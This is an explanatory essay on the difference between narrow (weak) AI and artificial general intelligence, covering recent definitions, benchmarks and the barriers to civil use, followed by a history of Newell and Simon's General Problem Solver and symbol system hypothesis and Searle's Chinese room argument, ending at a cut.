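# Weak AI and artificial general intelligence: what separates them, and how near AGI is to civil use

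## What the terms weak, narrow and general AI mean

Weak AI, which most researchers now call narrow AI, is artificial intelligence that can do only one task or a few related ones, such as playing chess or filtering spam. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that matches people across most or all cognitive tasks, meaning mental rather than physical ones. The goal is older than the term AGI, since Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of the field, wrote of "general intelligent action" in 1976.

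For decades the distinction caused little trouble. Goertzel (2023) pointed out in *Generative AI vs. AGI* that until very recently every AI system in practical use was clearly narrow. Newer programs write essays, translate, repair software and explain tax rules, all through the same text box. People who agree about what these programs can do still disagree about whether to call them AGI. The journalist George Musser wrote in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (September 2026) that AGI arrived several years ago by some older definitions, while by others AI systems still lack essential faculties. Any estimate of how near AGI is to everyday use therefore depends on the definition of AGI.

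### A chess program and an office worker

A chess program takes in a position and returns a move. The best ones beat every human player. Ask one to book a meeting room and nothing happens, because it has no way to receive the request. A small change inside chess itself is more telling. Let pawns move backwards, and somebody has to rewrite or retrain the program before it plays well again. Goertzel treats this as typical of narrow AI: change the context or the required behaviour a little, and a person generally has to reprogram or reconfigure the system to restore its competence. That is a more practical test than counting tasks, since there is no agreed way to count them. (Is translation one task, or one for every pair of languages?)

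*Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind paper that sorts AI systems into levels, treats learning new tasks and knowing when to ask for help as prerequisites of generality. An office worker does both. The worker may answer a customer's complaint, reconcile two spreadsheets, check a contract for its renewal date and learn new expenses software. Even if mediocre at all of these tasks, the worker can switch between them without being rebuilt, and asks for help when an instruction makes no sense. According to the paper, physical skill would make a system more general, but a system can be an AGI without it.

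ISO/IEC's international standard *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022) defines AGI as a system that addresses a broad range of tasks with a satisfactory level of performance. A note adds that people often use the term in a stronger sense, for a system that can do every task a human can. A chatbot on a phone arguably meets the first definition, but the second would require physical skills such as plumbing, because the standard counts physical actions as tasks. Most research definitions fall between the two, requiring human-level performance on most or all cognitive tasks but not on physical ones.

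"General-purpose AI" is easily confused with AGI because the names are similar. It means a system that can perform a variety of tasks, regardless of how it compares with people. Governments and their advisers tend to use this term, and it covers today's chatbots whether or not they count as AGI.

### Generality and performance

Performance is how well a system does a given task, usually compared with people, and generality is the range of tasks it can do. Much confusion about AGI comes from treating the two as the same thing.

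A pocket calculator divides nine-digit numbers faster and more accurately than any person, but it can do nothing outside arithmetic. A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, continues or answers whatever text a user gives it. The early ones would attempt a poem, a recipe or a legal letter, but did most of them badly. Musser draws the same contrast, describing the calculator as superhuman but narrow and the first language models as general but barely articulate. Morris and colleagues do not count the calculator as AI, but AI systems can also combine high performance with narrow scope. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, is near the top of their performance scale but remains narrow.

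Morris and colleagues define performance as the depth of a system's ability at a task, relative to humans, and generality as the range of tasks on which the system reaches a target level of performance. Generality therefore depends on performance, and a program that attempts every task but succeeds at none has no generality. The definitions also allow one system to hold several ratings at once. In September 2023, Morris and colleagues judged the leading chatbots competent at short essays and simple programming, but only around the level of an unskilled person at most other tasks, including mathematics.

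Definitions of "human-level" AI differ in which people they compare a system with. Morris and colleagues rank a system, task by task, against adults who have the relevant skill, so a test of written English compares it only with people who are literate and fluent in English. "Competent AGI", the level they consider closest to what most earlier writers meant by AGI, requires a system to perform at least as well as the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks. An office worker would fail this standard, because nobody is at once a median translator, a median programmer and a median tax adviser. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) sets a standard that one person could meet. It requires an AI to match or exceed the versatility and proficiency of one well-educated adult, not the combined knowledge and skills of all such adults. Two people can therefore apply a "human-level"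 standard to the same test results in good faith and reach opposite verdicts.

Researchers also disagree about whether "narrow" and "general" should be the only two categories. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, propose five degrees of generality. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a review of such criteria, summarizes their objection that Morris and colleagues treat generality as a yes-or-no property, when it depends on how many tasks a system has mastered and how varied they are. The objection looks right. *Defining AI Agents* gives protein structure prediction as an example of a narrow capability. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which over 100 independent experts helped to write, lists AlphaFold 3, a program that predicts the structures of proteins and other biological molecules, as general-purpose AI, because researchers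 can adapt such models to related tasks like predicting how proteins interact. Both classifications are defensible. AlphaFold 3 is much broader than a chess program but much narrower than an office worker, so neither category fits it well.

### Superintelligence, consciousness and the other "weak AI"

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds people in every area, not just in chess or arithmetic. The researchers who popularised the term AGI expected it to lead to superintelligence because they saw no reason for progress to stop at the human level, which Goertzel described to Musser as "an arbitrary point". They still distinguished the two ideas, but public discussion often confuses them. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, complained in Musser's article that many people who now say AGI either mean superintelligence or are asking whether the machine is conscious.

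Consciousness, or subjective experience, is a separate matter. Morris and colleagues define AGI by what a system can do rather than by the process inside it, so an AGI need not be conscious or understand anything the way a person does. Part of their reason is practical. Scientists have no agreed method for establishing whether a machine is conscious, so a definition that required consciousness would be of little use for tracking progress. Their definition won't satisfy people who think consciousness is what matters most, but it does make the question of civil use answerable, since a company choosing accounting software can check whether the accounts it produces are correct.

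"Weak AI" also has a philosophical meaning. John Searle used the term for the view that a computer is a tool for studying the mind, and "strong AI" for the view that the right program would itself be a mind. In that sense, a machine could do every job in an office and still be only weak AI. Many writers nonetheless use "strong AI" as a synonym for AGI and "weak AI" for narrow AI, so "narrow AI" is the clearer term.

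### Models, training and agents

In current AI, a model is a very large set of numbers and the arithmetic that turns an input into an output. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes how this works. Layers of simple units pass signals forward, and each number, or weight, sets how strongly one unit affects another. Training is the process of finding good weights. Developers feed the model examples, and when its output is wrong, an algorithm adjusts the weights to improve the next attempt. A language model's basic exercise is to predict the next piece of a text, repeatedly, across a vast quantity of writing, and developers don't program in the rules of grammar.

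Developing a leading general-purpose system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars for data, staff and computing, according to the same report, and developers spend most of that money before they have any customers.

Running a model is a continuing cost on top of training it. The weights usually stay fixed after training, but each question requires a new round of calculation, which uses chips, electricity and time. A short reply costs very little. However, developers have found that models do markedly better in mathematics, programming and science when they generate many intermediate steps before answering, and much of the recent improvement has come from this extra computing at the time of use. The answer a customer can afford may therefore be much worse than the best one the model can give.

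The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) defines an agent as an AI system that plans and acts towards a goal with the tools at its disposal. For example, a chatbot can draft a letter to a landlord, while an agent can also look up the address, send the letter and follow up to get a reply. A system can act without supervision and still be narrow, like a program that runs all day by itself but only trades shares.

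### Benchmarks

A benchmark is a standard set of tasks with a rule for scoring them, so that researchers can compare systems with one another or with people. If the questions and answers were in a model's training data, the model may score highly only because it memorized them. The United Nations panel notes that evaluators increasingly keep their questions private for this reason. The panel also reports that models now score almost perfectly on a growing number of benchmarks, so researchers can no longer use those benchmarks to tell a very capable model from an even better one.

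AI tests usually measure more than the bare model. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) recommends testing the whole system, including its built-in tools, because that is what people will actually use. The paper concedes that the intelligence testers attribute to a model then depends on the software around it, even though the model itself has not changed. This surrounding software is the test setup, and differences in it can lead to quite different scores for the same model, even when both are reported honestly.

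Even when the setup is fair and the score is clean, benchmark results often seem to overstate how useful a system is in practice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this the "evaluation gap" and attributes it to benchmarks leaving out many of the complications of real work, such as unfamiliar interfaces and unusual problems. The report also describes current abilities as "jagged", because a system may excel on a difficult benchmark and then fail at something basic. Burnell and colleagues want more and better benchmarks, but they still insist that anyone deploying a system must test it on the actual workflow.

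### Civil use

Civil use means routine use by the public, companies and public bodies. Laboratory trials, previews for a few selected customers and military operations do not count.

An AGI could exist without having any civil use, as Morris and colleagues accept. They count a system as an AGI once it has been shown to do the required tasks, because law, ethics and public acceptance can all keep a capable machine from being used. Hendrycks and colleagues likewise warn that their measure does not directly predict automation or the spread of AI through the economy. Showing that AGI exists therefore requires different evidence from showing that people can use it.

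The United Nations panel describes five stages: the technology, then access to it, adoption, diffusion across firms and countries, and finally economic outcomes. Access means that somebody could use the system. Adoption means that an organisation has built it into how work gets done, which takes skills, data and often a redesign of the work itself. Electricity reached factories decades before it clearly raised their productivity, because owners first had to rearrange the factories around electric motors. By the panel's count, over a billion people now use conversational AI every week. Access is therefore very wide, but we can't tell from the figure how many of these people use the most capable systems or rely on them for anything important.

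Narrow systems have the advantage of a clear task, so an institution can test them on it and plan around them. In India, AI has helped screen more than 600,000 people for diabetic retinopathy, a disease that can cause blindness. The panel credits the programme, along with the care network already in place to treat patients, with saving the sight of thousands. Making a system more general would not provide such a network. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel note that a general technology changes society only if it also keeps improving, spreads throughout the economy and gives rise to complementary inventions.

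A general system can be too expensive or too slow for civil use. Burnell and colleagues observe that a system that fixes a software bug in one minute is much more useful than one that takes six hours. Reliability is harder to achieve. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that current techniques reduce failures, but not to the level that many high-stakes settings require. Agents increase the risk because people have less chance to step in before a mistake does harm. The reliability needed depends on the job. A hospital might reasonably let a general-purpose system write up its paperwork but not diagnose patients.

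Some systems are not for sale to the public. According to the United Nations panel, leading developers have begun to restrict the deployment of models that exceed their internal risk thresholds. The developers define those thresholds themselves, with no standard method of evaluation and no outside verification, so the public has little way to judge whether a developer has good reason to hold back a particular model.

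## 1957 to 1976: Newell and Simon's general intelligent action

In a 1957 lecture written with Allen Newell, Herbert Simon announced that the world already contained "machines that think, that learn, and that create". Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) recounts that they expected such machines to improve quickly until they could take on the same range of problems as people. They had very little evidence for this at the time. The Logic Theorist, which they had written with Cliff Shaw of the RAND Corporation, could only prove theorems in formal logic. Their attempt at a more general program, the General Problem Solver (GPS), appeared at about the same time as the lecture.

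### The General Problem Solver

Newell, Simon and Shaw wanted to write a method of solving problems once and keep it separate from knowledge of any particular task. A chess program usually mixes the rules of chess with its method of choosing moves, so a programmer who wants a program for algebra has to start again. Their General Problem Solver (GPS) contained the method, and the person setting the task supplied the starting situation, the goal, the allowed moves, and a table showing which moves reduce which kinds of difference between the current situation and the goal.

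GPS uses means-ends analysis. It compares the current situation with the goal, picks out a difference, and looks for a move that reduces that kind of difference. If the move is legal, GPS makes it and compares again. If it isn't, GPS treats making the move legal as a new, smaller problem and applies the same method to it.

In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, a player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, using a spare peg and never putting a larger disc on a smaller one. At the start, the most important difference from the goal is that the largest disc is on the wrong peg. It can't move while other discs sit on top of it, so clearing them becomes the new problem. The method, which isn't specific to discs, reduces that problem to smaller ones until a disc is free to move.

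Newell and Simon (1975) defined general intelligent action in *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, their Turing Award lecture, which they gave in October 1975 and published in March 1976. They also recalled that many of GPS's basic mechanisms came from studying transcripts of volunteers thinking aloud while solving problems.

The lecture uses a school equation to show how means-ends analysis differs from guessing:

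AX + B = CX + D

A solution to an equation in X is a value of X that makes the two sides equal. The crudest program would try numbers one after another. Newell and Simon would not call that intelligent, and it may never finish. A program that tries 0, 1, 2 and so on will run forever on 5X + 3 = 2X + 4, because the solution is one third.

A better program compares the equation with the form that any answer must have, which is X alone on the left and no X on the right. It then removes the differences one at a time:

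1. There is an unwanted CX on the right. Subtract it from both sides and collect terms: (A − C)X + B = D.
2. There is an unwanted B on the left. Subtract it from both sides: (A − C)X = D − B.
3. X still has the unwanted multiplier (A − C). Divide both sides by it: X = (D − B)/(A − C).

With the numbers above, the program gets 3X + 3 = 4, then 3X = 1, then X = 1/3. (If A equals C, the last step would divide by zero, and the equation has either no solution or infinitely many.)

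The program uses two kinds of information. The first is the fixed rule that doing the same thing to both sides of the equation doesn't change its solution, so a program limited to such steps can't lose the answer. The second is the remaining difference, which changes at every step and determines what to do next. Using both, the program reaches the answer in three steps, none of them wrong.

Few problems are as orderly as this one, and Newell and Simon conceded that their example might look "pathological". In the puzzle of ferrying missionaries and cannibals across a river, someone has to row the boat back after almost every crossing, and each return trip puts more people on the starting bank. If the only difference GPS measures is the number of people still to cross, half of the necessary moves look like mistakes, so whoever sets up the task has to choose the differences carefully.

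In *GPS*, a book that grew out of George Ernst's 1966 thesis, Ernst and Newell (1969) tried the program on eleven kinds of task, including the Tower of Hanoi, the river crossing, calculus exercises, logic proofs, parsing simple sentences, continuing a series of letters, and measuring out water with jugs. The program used the same method throughout, on a far wider range of tasks than any chess program can attempt.

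The tasks were puzzles and textbook exercises, though, and somebody first had to translate each one into GPS's terms. That translation was most of the difficulty, and it was also the subject of their earlier paper, *Some issues of representation in a general problem solver* (1967). A description had to be general enough to express very different tasks and simple enough for the program to find differences and apply moves. One of the eleven tasks, crossing each of the seven bridges of Königsberg exactly once, has no solution. A mathematician can show this by counting the bridges at each piece of land, but GPS could only look for a route.

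GPS's method was general, but its success depended on a person who already understood the problem well enough to write it down in the right form, which is often a large part of solving it. Goertzel's test for narrow AI is whether a person has to rework the system when the task changes. GPS falls somewhere in the middle, because a new task needed a new description but no new method. Nearly a decade after the tests, Newell and Simon still regarded getting a machine to produce such descriptions itself as a frontier of research. Newell spent much of the rest of his career on this and related problems. The National Academy of Sciences' memoir *Allen Newell* (2024) describes his increasing focus on the inflexibility that kept GPS and the other early programs from becoming a general theory of the mind.

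### Symbols that refer to things

In their Turing lecture, Newell and Simon asked what sort of machine can be intelligent at all. Their answer was a physical symbol system.

For Newell and Simon, a symbol is a physical pattern, such as a group of electrical charges in a computer's memory. Symbols combine into expressions, in which they are physically related, for instance by being side by side. A physical symbol system contains expressions and processes that create, change, copy and destroy them. "Physical" means that engineers can build such a system from ordinary parts, and that the definition is not limited to the symbols people use.

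The description so far would also fit a machine that shuffles meaningless marks. Newell and Simon added two ideas, designation and interpretation, to connect the marks to objects and processes. An expression designates an object if the system can use the expression to affect the object, or to behave in a way that depends on the object. For example, the expression "room 12" in a hotel's computer designates the room if the computer can use the expression to lock the door or report whether the door is open. Interpretation is the special case in which an expression designates a process and the system can carry the process out. A stored instruction to lock room 12 at midnight is an expression the hotel's computer can interpret.

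Logicians first reduced reasoning to manipulating tokens by rules, deliberately setting aside what the tokens meant. Alan Turing showed in the 1930s that a machine could carry out such manipulations from a written description, and in the 1940s engineers began to store programs in the same memory as data, so that a machine could work on its own instructions. Designation came last, with list processing, which Newell, Simon and Shaw developed in 1956. A list could hold the address of another list, which could hold further addresses. Colleagues kept asking which list contained the actual data, and found it strange that none did.

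A system that can designate and interpret must meet five further requirements:

1. Any symbol can designate any expression. Nothing fixes in advance what a symbol may stand for.
2. For every process the machine can perform, there is some expression that designates it.
3. The machine has processes that can create any expression, and change any expression in any way.
4. Expressions are stable. Each one stays as it is until the machine explicitly changes or deletes it.
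5. The machine can hold an essentially unlimited number of expressions.

A basic pocket calculator fails. It can add, but it has no way to store an expression that stands for adding, let alone to build a longer procedure out of it. An ordinary computer with plenty of memory passes, and Newell and Simon were happy to say so. They weren't proposing a new machine. Their claim was about what the existing kind could do:

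"A physical symbol system has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action."

"Necessary" means that anything with general intelligence, including a person, will turn out on analysis to be a physical symbol system. "Sufficient" means that somebody could organize any large enough physical symbol system to show general intelligence. The system doesn't have to be intelligent already; a computer that only runs a company's payroll is a physical symbol system. The hypothesis implies that this kind of machine could have general intelligence, but it doesn't explain how to get there or how long it would take.

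Newell and Simon claimed that intelligence works by manipulating symbols, in brains as well as in machines. This is also a bolder claim than the familiar one that computers are universal. A universal computer can run any computation that somebody can specify, so if the brain computes, a computer could in principle copy it, perhaps nerve cell by nerve cell, but doing so would not tell us how intelligence works.

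Newell and Simon compared their hypothesis to the germ theory of disease, a short, general statement that guides scientists' search for causes. The comparison suits only half of the hypothesis. Germ theory is compatible with the many diseases that germs don't cause, but the claim that a symbol system is necessary for general intelligence allows no exceptions. One generally intelligent system that worked in some other way would refute that claim, without refuting the claim that a symbol system is sufficient. They accepted that the hypothesis could be false and that only evidence could settle it. Searle and other critics later attacked both halves.

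### What the definition requires

Newell and Simon defined general intelligent action as "the same scope of intelligence as we see in human action". In "any real situation", a system with this scope can produce "behavior appropriate to the ends of the system" and "adaptive to the demands of the environment", though only "within some limits of speed and complexity". A chess program is a useful test case because it meets some of these conditions very well.

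It fails most clearly on human scope, however well it plays. The phrase also sets an upper limit on the target. A system needs the range of abilities that people have, which does not cover every possible task, and it need not be superhuman at anything.

A real situation is one that nobody has simplified beforehand. Newell and Simon observed that when a task is limited enough, its designer can foresee every variation, which hides how much intelligence the task would otherwise take. Chess is a very limited task, with 64 squares, six kinds of piece and no hidden information. At a tournament, however, the clock may stop, or somebody may knock the board over and put a piece back on the wrong square. A human player will find a way to sort this out, but a chess program can't respond to a stopped clock if it has no way to represent one. Newell and Simon wanted machines that could act on people's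 behalf and handle whatever came up without help.

A decent chess program meets the condition that its behaviour suit its ends, because its moves serve the goal of checkmate, while a program that makes random legal moves does not. Newell and Simon measured intelligence by success at "stated ends", so it doesn't matter that a programmer chose the goal, or whether the goal is a good one. A parent playing against a six-year-old may lose on purpose so that the child enjoys the game. A program whose only goal is checkmate wins in a dozen moves, and by this definition it has behaved appropriately. A system could therefore have general intelligence and still be useless or even harmful.

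The requirement to adapt excludes fixed routines. A memorized list of chess openings is no help once the opponent plays a move that isn't on it. A program that works out a reply to each position does adapt, but only to changes that the rules of chess allow.

Newell and Simon's definition also allows for limits of speed and complexity, without which nothing would qualify. No person can play perfect chess, and it would be odd to deny a machine general intelligence because some problems are too big for it. But Newell and Simon gave no figures for these limits, so it is unclear whether a program that takes a week over each chess move would count. That pace is hopeless in a tournament and fine for chess by post. They also left out cost, so a machine could meet the definition and still be far too expensive for anyone to use.

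Newell and Simon also left out reliability. They wrote that suitable behaviour "can occur" but did not say how often. An assistant that files tax returns correctly one time in three would meet that standard, but few people would use it.

Unlike Morris and colleagues or Hendrycks and colleagues, Newell and Simon did not specify which people a system has to match. But they seem to have wanted physical skill, which these recent definitions leave out. Human action involves a body, and their list of what programs still did badly included robots that have to move around in real space.

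### Search, and why more of it is not more intelligence

According to Newell and Simon, a symbol system solves problems by searching. Stating a problem means supplying a test that recognizes a solution and a generator that produces candidates, and solving it means generating a candidate that passes the test. This deals with a puzzle in Plato's *Meno* about how anyone can look for a thing they don't know, or recognize it if they find it. A person can have the test without having a generator that produces the answer directly. For example, every chess player can recognize checkmate, but nobody has a procedure that produces only winning moves, so players and programs have to generate ordinary moves and estimate how good they are.

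The problem is that the candidates multiply quickly. If every position leads to B new ones, a program that looks D moves ahead must consider B to the power D lines of play. A chess player typically has about 30 legal moves, so looking two moves ahead, one for each side, gives 30² or 900 lines. Four moves ahead gives 810,000, and six gives 729 million. Even a computer 900 times as fast can look only two moves further in the same time.

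Newell and Simon put limited resources at the centre of their account of intelligence. They reasoned that a machine able to examine every branch of a search at once, however many there were, would hardly need to be intelligent, but that no person or computer faced with a real task can do this. A system with limited resources has to decide which branch to examine next, so its intelligence consists in "making wise choices of what to do next".

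Wise choices are possible only if the problem contains some pattern. On a well-made combination lock with 10,000 settings, a wrong setting gives no hint about the right one, so a genius and a fool will both need about 5,000 tries on average. Newell and Simon concluded that a problem must have some order, and that the system must be able to detect that order and change its search because of it. The phrase "any real situation" therefore carries an unstated condition, since intelligence helps only in situations with some structure to exploit.

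It also follows that the amount of search is a poor measure of intelligence. Newell and Simon reported that chess programs sometimes examined a million branches or more, while grandmasters seldom looked at more than a hundred and played much better. Grandmasters looked about as far ahead as the programs did, but considered very few moves at each point. A player who looks six moves ahead and considers two moves at every turn has 64 lines to examine, while one who considers thirty has 729 million. In the algebra example there was only one branch at each step, so there was only one line to follow, however many steps the solution took.

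On this view, a problem's difficulty is the amount of search it would demand from somebody who lacked the right knowledge. The lecture's best illustration is a chessboard with two diagonally opposite corner squares cut off. A full board has 64 squares, and 32 tiles will cover it if each tile covers two neighbouring squares. The problem is whether 31 tiles can cover the remaining 62 squares. A program could try every arrangement, which would take what Newell and Simon called "heavenly patience". Or it could use the fact that the two missing corners are the same colour, which leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other. Every tile covers one square of each colour, so 31 tiles can't cover the board.

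Newell and Simon did not know how a machine would come up with the idea of counting colours. They suspected that the machine would still have to search, but through possible ways of describing the board instead of possible arrangements of tiles. Ernst and Newell had met the same obstacle with GPS.

Knowledge can replace search. Studies suggested that a chess master recognizes about 50,000 patterns on the board, each linked to a suitable response, and so doesn't need to work most things out. Techniques such as means-ends analysis are for when that knowledge is missing. Researchers called them "weak methods", a term unrelated to weak AI, because they only slow the growth of the search, although they apply to almost anything. Researchers gave up that breadth for expert performance in programs such as DENDRAL, which worked out the structure of chemical compounds.

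Newell and Simon were wrong about the future of computer chess. They granted that theory didn't rule out playing good chess by brute force, but they thought the evidence had made it much less promising. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue, which examined roughly 200 million positions a second, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. *Overly Optimistic AI Predictions* contrasts that date with Simon's forecast of a computer champion within ten years of 1957. Deep Blue showed that enough computing could make up for poor selection of moves to search, at least in a closed game with fixed rules. Newell and Simon's underlying point still held, because Deep Blue searched far more than Kasparov but became strong only at chess.

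### The evidence they had

Newell and Simon knew of no way to prove their hypothesis by logic, so they relied on twenty years of experience. As evidence that symbol systems were sufficient for general intelligent action, they pointed to the scores, perhaps hundreds, of programs that researchers had built. Within ten or fifteen years, chess programs had gone from merely playing legal moves to competing with serious amateurs. Other programs dealt with language, visual scenes, speech and design. Newell and Simon saw no sign yet of a limit, and blamed the pace of progress mainly on modest funding and effort.

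Newell and Simon acknowledged that few programs worked at an expert's level. The best-known exceptions were DENDRAL and Arthur Samuel's checkers program, and some scheduling programs also did well. In chess and some kinds of theorem proving, programs were about as good as competent amateurs. Programs were nowhere near human level at tasks that required sight, hearing or movement.

A bigger gap is that nearly all of these programs were narrow. A hundred programs that each do one thing don't show that a single system could do all hundred and then learn another that nobody had planned for, as general intelligent action requires. Newell and Simon replied that the programs had more and more machinery in common, and that researchers could increasingly assemble large systems from shared parts. That was a reason for hope, but GPS, the program designed to be general, had only managed to solve puzzles.

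Newell and Simon turned to psychology to support the claim that symbol systems are necessary. Researchers had written programs that imitated how people solve problems, form concepts and use long-term memory, and Newell and Simon reported that such models dominated those areas. But a program that makes the same moves as a person shows only that symbol manipulation could produce those moves, and something else might produce them in the person. The models were also strongest on the kind of puzzle that suits a symbol system. Newell and Simon themselves attributed sight and hearing partly to specialized parallel machinery in the eye and ear.

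Newell and Simon also argued that the hypothesis had no serious competitor. They said that neither behaviourism nor Gestalt theory, then the main alternatives in psychology, had specified a mechanism that could perform a complex task, and that both were vague enough to be easily restated in terms of symbol processing. But if almost any rival can be restated in the hypothesis's terms, the lack of rivals is weaker evidence for it than they seem to have thought.

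Neural networks, the ancestors of today's language models, were one rival. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that simple versions had severe limits, and almost all funding for neural network research ended, according to a textbook history cited in Muehlhauser (2016), a review of old AI forecasts for the funder Open Philanthropy. The lack of competitors in 1975 may therefore have been partly due to funders' choices.

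### Simon's twenty-year forecast

The hypothesis included no date, but Simon had already written that machines would be capable, "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". People usually date this prediction to 1965, while Muehlhauser dates it to 1960. Both dates have a basis. *This week in The History of AI* notes that the sentence comes from Simon's essay "The New Science of Management Decision", and *Expert systems and artificial intelligence in decision support systems* lists that essay as one of three in his 1965 book *The Shape of Automation*. Machines missed the deadline, whether it was 1980 or 1985.

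Muehlhauser argues that people exaggerate how extreme the forecast was. In the same passage, Simon expected people to keep many jobs, including work on rough ground, some open-ended problem solving, and services that depend on face-to-face contact. Muehlhauser concludes that Simon may not have meant human-level AI. That doesn't follow, because Simon expected people to keep those jobs due to comparative advantage, which applies even when machines are better at everything.

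Langlois (2002), in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*, explains the reasoning from another of Simon's 1960 essays. Suppose computers do arithmetic a thousand times faster than bookkeepers, but take dictation only a hundred times faster than stenographers. An hour of computer time then replaces a thousand hours of bookkeeping or a hundred hours of dictation. A company with limited computer time will spend it on the arithmetic and employ fewer bookkeepers and more stenographers, even though the computer is also faster at dictation. Simon concluded that a forecast of what machines can do "says nothing of how we shall use them".

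This is a good argument, and it applies to any claim that AGI is about to transform everyday work, but it depends on computer time being scarce. If machines became cheap and plentiful enough, the company could give them the dictation as well.

Simon also saw that people can simplify a machine's surroundings instead of building a machine that adapts to them. Langlois gives the example of railways. A person can walk across almost any country, including open ground where a locomotive is useless, but once someone lays tracks, the locomotive is far better. Langlois expects companies to keep building specialized machines, whatever AI becomes capable of, because they are so productive when the work is predictable. If so, narrow AI may remain the sensible choice for much civil use even after AGI exists.

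Simon wrote in 1960 that machines would be technically capable of replacing people in every function of an organization in "much less than twenty-five years". Copying the brain's ability to solve problems might take only ten, he thought, while eyes, hands and legs would be harder. He was right about what would be harder, but his dates were badly wrong. In 1985 no machine could have taken over the whole job of an ordinary secretary. That was still true in 1994, when Simon told the magazine *Omni* that all the predictions had come true except the one about the chess champion. Langlois suggests that whether Simon was right depends on what one counts as duplicating human thought, which seems more lenient than the record deserves.

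Most of Simon's colleagues had been more cautious. Muehlhauser reports a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists who worked in or near the field. Only 27% expected computers with adult human intelligence within twenty years, while 42% thought it would take more than fifty. General problem solvers had proved very hard to build, and by the time Newell and Simon published their definition, many researchers had begun to write programs that were expert in one subject instead.

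## 1980 to 2007: Searle's weak and strong AI and other objections

Newell and Simon wanted their programs to do more than behave intelligently. In 1963 they wrote that the thinking they claimed for computers was exactly the same kind as human thinking. John Searle, a philosopher at the University of California, Berkeley, liked how plainly they put this but thought it was false. Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, named the claim "strong AI" to separate it from a more modest view.

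Weak AI is the modest view that the computer is a powerful tool for studying the mind. For example, a psychologist who writes a theory of memory as a program has to make the theory precise enough to test. Searle had no objection to this view, but he did object to strong AI, the view that a computer running the right program literally understands things and that the program explains how people understand them.

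### The Chinese room

Searle's main example was a program from Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one story a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burnt, and he storms out without paying. Most people will say he didn't eat it, although the story never mentions this. Schank's program could give the same answer because it contained a description of what usually happens in restaurants. Supporters of strong AI said the program understood the story.

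Searle imagined doing the program's work by hand. He sits in a locked room and knows no Chinese. People outside give him three batches of Chinese writing, with rules in English for matching the characters by their shapes and for choosing which characters to hand back. The people outside call the batches a script, a story and some questions, and they call what he hands back answers. He knows none of this. His argument then runs as follows:

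1. According to strong AI, running the right program is enough to understand Chinese.
2. Searle could run that program himself by following its rules.
3. His answers could be as good as a native speaker's.
4. He would still not understand a word of Chinese.
5. A computer running the program has nothing relevant that Searle lacks.
6. Running the program is therefore not enough to understand Chinese, and strong AI is false.

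The argument applies to any program, however good, so an opponent has to find a fault in its steps rather than write a better program.

The most common answer, the systems reply, is that Searle is only one part of a system that also includes the rules, the scratch paper and the stored characters, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle responded that he could memorize everything, do all the work in his head and even leave the room. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

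A defender can say that the man now contains two systems, one for English and one for Chinese. Searle replied that the English system knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only which squiggle follows which. He accused his opponents of begging the question, since their only reason for crediting the Chinese system with understanding was that it gave the right answers. But Searle denied that it understands because of what the man would report in English, and his opponents don't expect the English system to know what the Chinese one understands. Neither side has proved its case, and no real person could memorize the rules for fluent Chinese, which makes intuitions about such a person hard to trust.

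The robot reply is to put the computer in a robot with a camera, arms and legs, so that its symbols have some connection with real things. Searle pointed out that anyone who makes this reply already concedes that thinking is more than manipulating symbols. He then imagined himself inside the robot in place of the computer. Some of the characters he receives come from the camera, and some of those he sends out move the legs, but he doesn't know that and follows the same rules as before. Anyone who accepted the systems reply will again say that he is only part of the system.

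Other critics proposed a program that copies the firing of nerve cells in a Chinese speaker's brain. Searle imagined replacing the nerve cells with water pipes and having the man open and close the valves. The pipes would reproduce the pattern of firing, but neither they nor the man would understand Chinese. By the same reasoning, a neural network running as a program on a computer would understand nothing either.

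Searle accepted that some machines can think, because he considered brains to be machines, and he allowed that an artificial one might think too if it had the same causal powers as a brain. He never specified those powers beyond saying that they depend on biology or something equivalent, so his argument gives engineers no test to apply to a new machine.

### A general machine could still be "weak"

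Searle assumes that the room's answers are as good as a native speaker's, so his argument sets no limit on what a machine could do. He agreed that if a robot behaved just like a person, it would be "irresistible" to credit it with a mind, at least until we learned that it was only running a program. If such a robot could handle whatever came up, it would show general intelligent action, but Searle would still deny that it understood anything.

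The opposite combination is possible too. Schank's program was narrow by any standard, but its admirers thought that it understood its stories. If they were right, it was narrow AI and a case of strong AI at the same time. John McCarthy, another founder of the field, wrote that even thermostats can be said to have beliefs, and few machines are narrower than a thermostat. (Searle thought that any theory with this consequence had refuted itself.)

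Later writers nevertheless borrowed Searle's terms to distinguish general systems from narrow ones. In his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil used "strong AI" for machine intelligence with the full range of human intelligence, and contrasted it with "narrow AI". It is easy to see how this happened, since "strong" and "weak" sound like degrees of ability to a reader who hasn't met Searle's definitions.

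Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* defines the terms differently again, with weak AI as the claim that machines could act as if they were intelligent and strong AI as the claim that such machines would really be thinking. This strong AI is close to Searle's, but his weak AI was about how to study the mind, not about what machines could do. Russell and Norvig wrote that most AI researchers take weak AI for granted and don't care about strong AI, because a program that works is equally useful whether people call it real intelligence or a simulation. That attitude is sensible for somebody building a translation program, but it doesn't answer Searle's question, which wasn't about usefulness.

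### Skill without rules or models

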